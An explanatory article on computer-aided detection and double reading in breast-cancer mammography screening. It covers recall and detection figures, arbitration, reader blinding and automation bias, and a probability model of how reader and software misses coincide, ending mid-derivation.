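# Computer-aided detection and double reading in mammography screening

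## How screening mammograms are read and where software enters

Mammography screening is the routine breast X-ray of women without symptoms, done to find cancer while it is still easy to treat. A trained reader looks at the images and decides whether the woman needs further tests. In many countries two readers do this for every woman, because any one reader misses some cancers. Computer-aided detection is software that analyses the same images and either marks suspicious areas for the reader or produces its own assessment. Manufacturers have sold it since the late 1990s, first as an aid to the reader and later also as a replacement for one of the two readers. Both uses rely on the reader and the software catching each other's mistakes. How well they do this depends a good deal on what the reader has seen of the software's output before deciding.

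### The examination and its two errors

A screening examination normally consists of four images, two views of each breast. England invites women aged 50 up to 71 every three years; Sweden invites women from 40 to 74, at intervals of 18 or 24 months. Radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) read the images, as do breast clinicians and specially trained radiographers in Britain.

Cancer is rare among women who attend screening. English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). At that rate, a reader who interprets 5,000 examinations a year will see about 45 such cancers.

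The reader can miss a cancer (a false negative) or recall a healthy woman (a false positive). Recall means calling a woman back for further tests because her mammogram looks suspicious, and most recalls are false alarms. Of 1,000 women screened in England around 2009, about 42 went back for tests and 8 of those had cancer, according to national programme figures quoted in *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (Brentnall, Duffy and colleagues, 2011).

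A later and fuller count comes from Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, who followed 115,973 women screened at five UK services in 2015 and 2016. The services recalled 4.0% of women and found about 8 cancers per 1,000. Another 3 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is a breast cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The information sheet in Public Health England's *Breast screening* guidance gives patients the same figure of 3. Rounded, a batch of 1,000 women looks like this:

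| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| All | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, here 8 of 11, or 73%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, here 957 of 989, or just under 97%. Small changes in specificity greatly affect workload and worry, because each percentage point lost means recalling about ten more women without cancer per 1,000 screened, which is more than the eight women whose cancer is found.

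Sensitivity depends on which cancers a study counts. Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next routine screen three years later, about 7 more per 1,000. Including these in the denominator lowers sensitivity to 8 of 18, or 44%, even though the readings are unchanged. The software they tested had a sensitivity of 54% on this longer count and 91% when they counted only the cancers found at the original screen. Sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if both followed the women for the same time and in the same way.

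Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two experienced radiologists review the last screening images of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. In 61% of cases the radiologists saw no sign of cancer, even in hindsight. In 26% they saw signs too subtle to justify a recall, and in 13% they judged that the original readers had missed or misread the cancer. The last two shares are probably somewhat high, because the reviewers knew that every woman had cancer. Of the three interval cancers in the batch above, perhaps one left any sign that a second check could have caught.

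### One reader or two

In the United States, a single reader usually assesses each mammogram. Most other countries with screening programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, and European guidelines recommend it, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. If both readers find nothing, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a consensus meeting.

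Local rules for double reading vary. Three of the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues sent only disagreements to arbitration, or between 2.7% and 3.9% of women. The other two sent every case that either reader had flagged, and arbitrated 5.6% and 12.1%. Double reading is blinded if the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision. Only one of the five services used blinded reading, so in the other four the first reader's decision could influence the second's even without software.

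Arbitration exists mainly to protect healthy women from needless recalls. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured its effect on 45,602 women from two London centres, with 22 readers redoing the arbitrations in pairs. If a flag from either of the two original readers had been enough for recall, specificity would have been 91.3%. Arbitration raised it to 96.5%, but also dismissed some cancers that one reader had correctly flagged, lowering sensitivity on the long count from 55.7% to 48.0%. Arbitration can also overrule a correct flag from software.

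### Early CAD

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, from R2 Technology of Los Altos, California, on 26 June 1998. It is a good example of early CAD software, which predates deep learning, and British researchers used versions of it in several studies.

Mammograms were then sheets of film. Staff scanned them with a digitiser, and pattern-recognition algorithms searched the digital copy for masses and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can accompany an early cancer. The software then produced a reduced copy of the mammogram, on a screen or on paper, with marks called prompts at the places the reader should look at again. It did not give an overall assessment of the woman. In the version used in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), an asterisk stood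 for a mass, a triangle for calcifications and a four-pointed star for both together, and a larger mark meant a higher score from the algorithm.

Gilbert and colleagues set the software's thresholds to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, which produced about 2.5 false marks per four-film case. An earlier evaluation, cited in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), found an average of 2.06 prompts per case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women produces about 2,000 prompts, of which at most a couple of dozen can mark a cancer. Readers therefore had to become good at dismissing false prompts, and Gilbert and colleagues trained theirs for two months, using practice sets in which the share of cancers fell in steps from 25% to 5%.

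According to the device's entry in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the radiologist was to look at the marks after the initial reading, to reduce oversights. Readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot, and others because they see the spot and dismiss it. The marks were meant to remedy the first kind of miss. An extra mark can only help a reader who has already searched the films properly, and a missing mark should not change the reader's assessment, because the software was not designed to clear suspicious findings.

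When the software misses a cancer, the cancer is either unmarked, meaning there is no prompt anywhere on the images, or wrongly marked, meaning all the prompts are in other places. Both were common in the study by Gilbert and colleagues. Of its 312 cancers, 119 were prompted in the right place, 85 had prompts only elsewhere, and 108 had no prompts. Many of the 312 came to light only years after the images were taken and may have been barely visible on them. The software did far better with cancers that the original readers had found at the time, correctly prompting 80 of 85. When a cancer is wrongly marked, the prompts elsewhere distract the reader. When it is unmarked, the reader sees images with no prompts, which was less usual, since 64% of normal cases had at least one.

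### Deep-learning software

Newer software uses neural networks, which learn from large collections of past mammograms. Its main addition is a score for the whole examination. Lång and colleagues describe how one widely studied product, Transpara, works. Two networks search the images, one for calcifications and one for soft-tissue lesions. The software combines their findings into suspicious regions and scores each region from 1 to 100. On the image, it marks regions that score above 60, a default threshold the user can change. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, based on the most suspicious finding.

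That last number ranks the examination by how suspicious it is. The manufacturer calibrates the scale so that each score covers about a tenth of screening examinations, so a 10 means the case is among the most suspicious tenth. Only about 44 in 1,000 women with a score of 10 have cancer. To decide whom to recall, someone has to choose a cut-off on the finer underlying scale. Recalling everyone above 9.01 would bring back about 10% of women, while a cut-off of 9.67 would bring back 4% and one of 9.92 would bring back 1%.

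A threshold chosen on one set of images does not always suit another. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at two London services in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

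An examination can receive a high score, and so count as a success for the software, even when the marks direct a human reader to the wrong place. Among the interval cancers that the same software had flagged at the earlier screen, it had identified the right breast in 88% and the exact lesion in 58%. Marks can also be missing because of a setting. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes a project in the Norwegian programme where no region marks were available for examinations with scores of 1 to 7, so a reader could conclude from an unmarked image only that the overall score was low.

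### Four places for the software

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* groups the uses of deep-learning software in double reading into three categories: the software acts as an independent reader, determines how many people read each case, or marks the image for a human who makes the decision. The last category is worth splitting by whether the marks appear from the start or only after the reader has examined the image without them.

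In 1998, the FDA approved an arrangement in which readers see the software's prompts only after examining the mammograms themselves. Gilbert and colleagues enforced this order by having readers record any abnormalities on a form before opening the prompts. Readers therefore form their first opinion independently, but they make the final decision with the prompts in view and can revise that opinion in either direction.

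When prompts are shown from the start, the reader has no separate first opinion, or at least no record of one. This arrangement can be hard to distinguish from one in which the reader looks at the films first. In the British experiments that Alberdi and colleagues describe, readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. But the prompts were on a paper printout that came with the films, and readers marked their findings on the same printout, so whether they looked at the films first depended on their own discipline.

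Software can also act as a separate reader whose assessment counts in the procedure. The human readers decide without seeing it, and a disagreement goes to another person or to arbitration. The effect of a software miss depends heavily on whether the software replaces one of the two human readers or is added to both. In the workflows tested in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the software's assessment replaces the second reader's when it matches the first reader's, and a second human reads the case only if the two differ. A cancer that both the first reader and the software miss therefore gets no further review. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it, two radiologists read every case without seeing the software's result, and a high software score could send a case to the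 consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. If the software misses a cancer in that design, two radiologists still read the case, as they would have without the software.

Readers usually stop being blinded to the software's output at arbitration. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, neither the two readers nor the third who settled their disagreements could see that output. If they decided against recall but the software had flagged the case, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed it, knowing why it had been sent to them and seeing the regions the software had marked.

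When software is used for sorting, it scores each examination before a human reads it. The best-known example is MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes the sorting rule, under which examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one reader and those with a score of 10 went to two. Given how the scale is calibrated, about nine women in ten have a single reader. MASAI also gave its radiologists the software's output as decision support, so it combined sorting with annotation. Even without marks on the image, a reader who knows the rule can infer something about the score from whether a case is assigned to one reader or two. Cancers that the software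 misses by giving them a low score also get less human checking, with one reader instead of two.

### How two checks fail together

If a reader and the software each miss one cancer in four, they will both miss one in sixteen when their misses are unrelated, and as many as one in four when they miss the same ones. Error dependence means that two checkers miss the same cancers more often than their separate miss rates would predict. It has two sources.

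Some cancers, such as a faint mass in dense tissue, are hard for both radiologists and software to detect. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, analyzed data from a British trial in which 50 readers read the same cases with and without early CAD. The readers made more mistakes on the cases that the software got wrong, even when they worked without prompts. They could not have been following the software in those readings, because they had not seen its output.

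The other source is that one checker influences the other. Colleagues on the same project sat with readers and asked them to think aloud. One reader said of a case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" and decided that she would probably recall the woman. Others took the absence of a prompt as evidence that a case was normal. This was reasonable, because most mammograms carried prompts and one without any was more likely to be normal, but it means that a reader can drop her own suspicion of a cancer because the software didn't mark it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, including the absence of a prompt, against the evidence or without checking it. A second reader who sees the first reader's decision can be influenced in much the same way.

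Blinding prevents the influence but doesn't help with cancers that are hard for both readers and software to detect. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning the software towards the cancers that people tend to miss, which might help even if its average sensitivity stayed the same. The gain would still depend on readers acting on the extra prompts and not becoming more inclined to treat an image without prompts as normal.

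## What a second human reader adds and how independent the two readers are

Software that replaces the second reader has to make up for what that reader contributed. In three large digital programmes, the second reader finds roughly 0.7 to 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one for every 1,200 to 1,500 examinations read a second time. The number of extra recalls varies much more, because it depends on how a programme resolves disagreements between readers.

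### Extra cancers and extra recalls

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8%. The effect on recall varied widely between studies.

The evidence review behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) is less favourable on recalls. Across seven cohort studies, double reading with consensus or arbitration raised detection from 460 to 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms. Recalls also seemed to rise, from 6,030 to 6,512, although the data are compatible with no change. Three of the studies counted interval cancers, which fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000. That fall is the best sign that detecting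 the extra cancers matters to patients, but much of this evidence comes from film mammography. Ten members of the guideline panel voted to describe the benefit as "small", nine voted for "moderate", and one abstained.

Newer programme data help separate the effect of the second reading from the effect of the rule for resolving disagreements. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 33 English centres. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied a Dutch region that recalled every woman either reader flagged. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, did a similar analysis for the Copenhagen region, which settles disagreements by arbitration. The rates below are calculated from the counts in the three papers.

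| | England | Netherlands | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 | 54,808 |
| If the readers disagree | Arbitration | Recall | Arbitration |
| Recalls per 1,000, first reader alone | 48 | 30 | 35 |
| Recalls per 1,000, double reading | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, first reader alone | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, double reading | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

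The gain in cancers detected is nearly the same in all three countries, but recalls rise in one and fall in the other two. In England the two readers together flagged 62 women per 1,000, and arbitration cut this to 41. That is below the first reader's own 48 because the first reader's flags also go to arbitration when the second reader disagrees, and many turn out to be unnecessary. The Dutch region had no arbitration. Its second readers added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers, or between seven and eight recalls per extra cancer, compared with fewer than five for each cancer the first readers found.

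The English rate for the first reader leaves out cancers that this reader flagged but arbitration dismissed, so the gain from a second reader is slightly overstated. The Danish rate includes such cancers. In the Danish data, double reading added 0.7 cancers per 1,000 compared with the first reader alone, but would have added 1.1 compared with the second reader alone, who was usually more senior. Every first reader in these data also knew that a colleague would look at the same images. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if no one else were going to read the images.

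The cancers that only the second reader finds are also somewhat less threatening on average. In the English data, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the other invasive cancers. Some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman, and nobody can tell how many of the extra cancers are of this kind.

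### What arbitration does with a cancer that one reader flagged

When only one reader flags a mammogram, the woman benefits only if arbitration upholds the flag. The most detailed evidence comes from Norway, where two radiologists independently score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion). A score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to a consensus meeting. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women through this process and for two years afterward. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) had a normal score from one of the two radiologists. *Screening-detected breast cancers*, an earlier analysis of just over a million Norwegian screenings, found almost the same share, 23.6%.

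The meetings recalled about a quarter of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the 27,008 women not recalled, 97 developed an interval cancer, and another 243 had cancer detected at the next screen. So the meetings had recalled about two in three of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and who turned out to have cancer by the next screen.

Only some of the rest can be blamed on the meetings. The analysis is by woman, so the later cancer may have been away from the spot that worried the radiologist, or even in the other breast. Women with two normal readings also developed interval cancers, at 1.7 per 1,000, and at that rate one would expect about 45 of the 97 anyway. That leaves an excess of about 50 interval cancers, against some 27,000 women who avoided a recall. The delay can harm those 50 women. Interval cancers after a dismissal had a median size of 20 mm, and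 42% had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 11 mm and 16% for cancers found when the meetings recalled a woman whom only one reader had flagged. Part of the gap is because interval cancers tend to grow fast in any case.

English data suggest a similar loss. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, tabulated the decisions of blinded pairs of readers for 401,682 women and counted every cancer diagnosed up to and including the next screen. At least one reader had flagged 3,931 of the women with cancer, but the programme diagnosed only 3,539 at the same screen. About one in ten flagged cancers was therefore diagnosed later. Arbitration probably accounts for most of these delays, although further tests may have wrongly cleared some recalled women. Measured against all the cancers counted, sensitivity fell from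 57% to 52%, a slightly smaller loss than in the London arbitrations that Warren and colleagues studied.

The proportion of disputed cases that arbitrators recall varies between units. In *Arbitration cancers*, Garnett (2011) audited two screening rounds in Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire and counted 5,635 arbitrations, of which 27% led to recall, and 128 cancers. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) report that a unit in Northern Ireland recalled 38% of 815 disputed cases and found 40 cancers. Neither count includes cancers in women whom the arbitrators decided not to recall, so the figures cannot show which unit better balanced finding cancers against avoiding unnecessary recalls.

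### Whether the second reader follows the first

All of this assumes that the second reader forms an independent opinion. In many English centres, she can see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used the difference between centres to measure how much this matters in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. They analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34% of the women, the second reader was blinded, meaning the screening computer showed only "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion.

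When the first reader wanted a recall, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they were blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if they could see it. First readers flag about 53 women per 1,000, so seeing the decision produces about three more agreed recalls per 1,000. At most centres, women whom both readers recall go straight for tests without arbitration, so the overall recall rate was a little higher without blinding (41.6 per 1,000) than with it (39.6). Readers detected 8.6 cancers per 1,000 without blinding and 8.8 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was 82.6% without blinding and 82.4% with it.

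By contrast, second readers showed no sign of being influenced by a first reader's decision that a woman was normal. Among women at their first screen whom the first reader had passed as normal, the second reader recalled 2.3%, whether or not the first reader's decision was visible. This is encouraging, because relying on a colleague's normal reading is the human counterpart of trusting an image that the software has left unmarked. However, nearly all the women screened were healthy, so this average would not reveal a few cancers that second readers dismissed because a colleague had seen nothing.

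Centres chose whether to blind second readers to the first reader's decision, and those that did may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women in blinded sessions (5.09%) than in unblinded ones (5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to see. They may have read differently because they knew whether a colleague would see their opinion, or the centres that blinded may have had more cautious or more experienced staff. In the six centres that used both arrangements, the odds of recall were 12% lower with blinding, close to the 13% in the main analysis. Differences between centres are therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

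Dutch results summarised by Cooper and colleagues suggest that a first reader's "normal" can influence the second reader. Sensitivity was 83.1% when second readers were blinded to the first reader's result and 75.5% when they were not, with 1.5 and 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens respectively. Blinding also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Because any flag led to recall in that programme, a second reader who merely copied a recall changed nothing. The lower sensitivity and recall rate without blinding therefore suggest that second readers flagged fewer additional women when they knew that the first reader had seen nothing.

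The Dutch team then had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively. Sensitivity fell to 76% with blinding and 72.7% without, which removed more than half of the advantage of blinding. Independent readers disagree more often, and arbitration then dismisses some of the extra cancers they find. This may be why blinding made so little difference to detection in England, where every centre arbitrates.

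How often two readers agree also seems to depend on who reads first. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 examinations from north-east Scotland, read by 11 people in 81 pairings. The first reader's opinion was hidden from the second reader by default, but the second reader could choose to see it. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced of the two, and less when the second was. If experience only made readers more accurate, it should raise agreement in either position, so the pattern looks like second readers deferring to more experienced first readers. The records could not show when second readers had looked at the first opinion. Agreement had no measurable relation to the cancer detection rate, but with so few readers and no data on interval cancers, the study could have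 missed a moderate effect.

### Reading the batch in opposite orders

Two readers might also miss the same cancers because they tire at the same point. Readers in England work through batches of about 35 women, and both normally start at the top of the list. Laboratory studies of watch-keeping tasks have often found that people detect fewer targets over time. If that happens in screening, both readers are most likely to miss cancers in the same women, those at the end of the list.

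Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether changing the second reader's order would help detect more cancers. Their randomised trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres, with 360 readers. A computer assigned each batch of mammograms either to the usual arrangement, in which both readers went through it in the same order, or to one in which the second reader went through it in reverse. The team expected reversal to produce more disagreements, because an alert reader would catch what a tired one had missed, and expected arbitration of these disagreements to lead to more cancers being detected. Based on earlier records, they hoped to detect one more cancer per 2,000 women.

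| | Same order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The confidence interval for detection runs from two fewer to four more cancers per 10,000 women, so the trial rules out the hoped-for gain of five but not a smaller one. The second reader's ability to see the first reader's decision does not explain the result, because detection was again 0.88% and 0.87% at the 16 centres with blinded second readers, which covered 366,824 women.

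The most likely reason for the null result is that readers tired little over a batch. A single reader was as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. Recalls did fall, from 6.4% of women at the start of a batch to 4.6% at position 40, so readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on without missing more cancers. Reversing the order did not increase disagreements, perhaps because the extra women flagged early in a batch differ from reader to reader.

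The trial rules out both readers tiring on the same women within a batch as the cause of an important share of missed cancers. But a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the team did not record how long readers had worked that day or how many breaks they took, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a long day or a heavy week. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, which would dilute a small effect. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* lists only four studies of this kind from real workplaces among 608 publications on the subject.

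### How far two blinded readers miss the same cancers

A second reader is good at catching what the first misses through distraction or a habit such as neglecting the edges of the image, but helps less with cancers that are hard for everyone to detect. In a case from *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026), the first reader overlooked a faint asymmetry, probably because it lay at the edge of the image, and the second reader reported it.

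Quinn and colleagues' tables allow an estimate of how often two readers miss the same cancers when neither can see the other's decisions. Among women who had been screened before, 5,577 had a cancer diagnosed by the end of the next screening round. The first reader had not flagged 2,802 of them, and the second had not flagged 2,675. If these misses had been unrelated, both readers would have missed about 1,344 of the women. Both actually missed 2,464.

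At face value, that is a very strong dependence between the readers' errors, but the count includes cancers that were not yet visible or did not yet exist, which both readers would miss. The second reader missed only 8% of the cancers that the first had flagged. A lower limit comes from assuming that she also missed 8% of the visible cancers that the first reader overlooked. She caught 338 of those, so she would have missed about 28, and all the other cancers on which neither reader acted would have to have been invisible.

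That is hard to believe, because in the Swedish review by Lång and colleagues, 39% of interval cancers showed at least subtle signs on the earlier images. The same share of the 641 interval cancers in this English group would be about 250. Arbitration will have dismissed some of these after only one reader flagged them. If the Norwegian rate applies, that happened in perhaps one in eight of all interval cancers, which still leaves well over 100 with visible signs that neither reader flagged. These proportions come from other countries, and many of the signs were too faint to justify a recall. Still, the number of visible cancers that both readers miss is probably several times what independence would predict, even when neither has seen the other's opinion.

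Software that replaces a second reader therefore replaces someone who tends to miss many of the same cancers as the first reader and who, at many centres, can see the first reader's decision. A fair test is whether the programme still finds the extra 0.7 to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 that the second reader found, counted after arbitration and at a similar recall rate. It would be unfair to expect the software's misses to be unrelated to the first reader's, because no human second reader's are.

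## A probability model of one reader and one machine

Two people who read the same mammograms miss many of the same cancers, even when neither knows what the other decided. Before anyone sold software for reading mammograms, engineers had studied a similar problem in aircraft and railway signalling systems. Some of these systems run two separately written programs so that one can compensate for the other's faults, and the benefit depends on how often both fail together. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied the same reasoning to a reader who uses early CAD.

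The model treats the reader and the software as two components of one system, whose output is a single decision to recall or not. A trial that compares reading with and without software gives one overall difference, which holds for the cases and readers in that trial. In the British trial behind the model, a third of the cases were cancers, compared with about 1% in screening. Breaking the overall difference into parts lets researchers estimate what would happen with other cases, other readers or better software. The model covers only women who have cancer, so a failure always means that a woman with cancer is not recalled. The same equations, with different numbers, would describe false alarms.

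### Parallel detection

The model begins with the manufacturer's intended procedure, in which the reader searches the films before looking at the prompts. She has to notice suspicious features (detection) and decide whether they justify a recall (classification), and the software helps only with detection. Strigini and colleagues call this parallel detection, because a feature reaches classification if either the reader or the software detects it.

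A cancer can then go without a recall in two ways:

P(no recall) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader dismisses it)

Suppose a reader overlooks 10% of cancers and dismisses 15% of those she examines. Working alone, she fails to recall 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%. If she uses software that misses 20% of cancers, and its misses are unrelated to hers, together they overlook 2%. The share she fails to recall then falls to 2% plus 15% of 98%, or 16.7%. Even perfect software would only reduce it to 15%, because she would still dismiss some of the cancers she examined.

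The 2% in this example is the naive product of the two miss rates, 0.10 × 0.20. The general formula has one more term:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

A cancer's case difficulty for the reader is the probability that the reader misses it, and its case difficulty for the software is the probability that the software misses it. The covariance is the average product of the two difficulties over all cancers, minus the product of the two average miss rates. It is zero if a cancer's difficulty for the software does not help predict its difficulty for the reader, and positive if cancers that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

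The covariance can be positive even if neither checker influences the other. If a cancer's difficulty for the reader and its difficulty for the software are both known, the two may fail on it independently, so the software's result would not change the estimated chance that the reader misses it. But for a cancer picked at random, the difficulties are unknown. A software miss is then evidence that the cancer is hard, which makes a miss by the reader more likely too.

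This argument comes from research on duplicated computer programs, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001). In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that one should expect this because some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer to handle correctly.

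The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two separately written programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs if their failures were unrelated. Instead, both fail on 0.37%, over a hundred times as many, because nearly all the failures fall on a few hard inputs. The second program is still worth having, but it removes about a third of the failures instead of almost all of them.

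The covariance can also be negative if each checker does well on the cases the other does badly on. Two checkers would then do better together than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues think this may be little more than a mathematical curiosity for computer programs, since nobody can assume it without measuring it. One might hope for more from a radiologist and a program, which work in very different ways.

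### Shared difficulty in sixty cancers

The British trial provides real figures. Its 60 cancers were 40 that screening had found and 20 interval cancers that the original readers had missed (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005, *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*). Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed the results and called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers had missed it without prompts. They also divided the 50 readers by how well each reader told cancers from normal cases. The first two rows of percentages below come from their sensitivities for the 44 less discriminating readers, working without prompts, and for the software. The last row is calculated from those figures and does not appear in their paper.

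| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Readers miss | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| Software misses | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Both miss, if independent within each class | 1.8% | 51.9% | 14.3% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates, 25.3% and 31.7%, gives 8.0%. Multiplying the rates within each class and then averaging over the classes gives 14.3%. The difference of 6.3 percentage points is the covariance. It arises even though the calculation assumes that reader and software misses are independent within each class.

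Out of 100 such cancers, one of these readers misses about 25 on her own. If her misses were unrelated to the software's, the software would mark 17 of those 25. If the same cancers tend to be hard for both, it marks only 11. The software would then help her less than its sensitivity suggests, even if she acted on every prompt.

The readers' miss rates differ between the classes partly because Povyakalo and colleagues used the readers' misses to define the classes. They did not use the software's results, so the rise in its miss rate from 17.8% to 73.3% is a real finding, though an imprecise one. The software correctly marked 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on them runs from about 45% to 92%. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the 60 cancers the software marked correctly, since the figures by difficulty add up to 41 but it gives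 45 elsewhere. The readers' miss rates count all failures to recall, including cancers that a reader noticed and dismissed, so they overstate the rate of detection misses, which is what the parallel model requires.

Dividing cancers into two classes is crude, since some difficult cancers are harder than others, but a direct count needs no classes. In the same trial, Alberdi and colleagues had 2,994 decisions on cancers that readers made with the prompts hidden. In 427 of them, or 14.3%, the reader did not recall the woman and the software had also missed the cancer. This analysis counts 45 cancers as correctly marked by the software, and if the errors of reader and software were independent, the figure would be only 6.2%. The match with the 14.3% in the table is partly a coincidence, because the direct count covers all 50 readers and fewer software misses. In both calculations, the reader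 and the software together missed roughly twice as many cancers as they would have if their errors were independent.

The direct count also sets an upper limit on the benefit. Without prompts, readers missed a cancer 741 times, and the software had correctly marked it in 314 of those cases. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and lost none of the cancers they found unaided, 427 misses would have remained, so the software could have prevented at most 42% of the misses. These results apply to early CAD and a selected set of cancers. Deep-learning software may share fewer or more of its misses with radiologists.

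### When the software affects the reader

Strigini and colleagues concluded that the parallel model was unsuitable, although the reader's part of it could be estimated from the many existing studies of readers without software. The model requires separate figures for how often readers overlook a cancer and how often they notice one but dismiss it. Noticing and judging may not be separate mental steps, and nobody can observe where one ends and the other begins. A reader may also judge a feature differently because the software has marked it.

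Following the official order of steps does not guarantee independence either. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues conjecture in *Computer Aided Detection* that a reader who knows prompts are coming may let a doubtful case pass at first, expecting the software to mark it if it matters. If they are right, the software can cause a missed cancer even if the reader breaks no rule and never changes her mind after seeing the prompts.

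Strigini and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, called sequential because the software processes the case first and the reader then decides with its output at hand. It makes no assumption about how the output affects her:

P(Hf) = P(Hf | Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf | Mf) × P(Mf)

Hf ("human fails") means that the reader does not recall a woman with cancer. Ms ("machine succeeds") means that the software marks the cancer, and Mf ("machine fails") means that it does not. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(Hf | Mf) is the reader's miss rate among cancers the software missed. The formula is a weighted average of the reader's two miss rates.

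When readers in the British trial could see the prompts, they missed 12.4% of the cancers that the software had marked and 59.4% of those it had not marked. The software had marked three-quarters of the cancers, so the readers' overall miss rate was 0.124 × 0.75 + 0.594 × 0.25 = 0.242, or about 24%.

These averages again hide differences between cases. Strigini and colleagues therefore divide cancers into classes, each containing cases of similar difficulty, and label a class x. The share of all cancers that belong to class x is p(x). They then define an index for each class:

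t(x) = P(Hf | Mf, x) − P(Hf | Ms, x)

This is the amount by which the reader's miss rate is higher when the software misses a cancer of class x than when it marks one. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the software is right. If it is 0, her success does not depend on the software's. With this index the formula becomes:

P(Hf) = sum over all classes of p(x) × (P(Hf | Ms, x) + P(Mf | x) × t(x))

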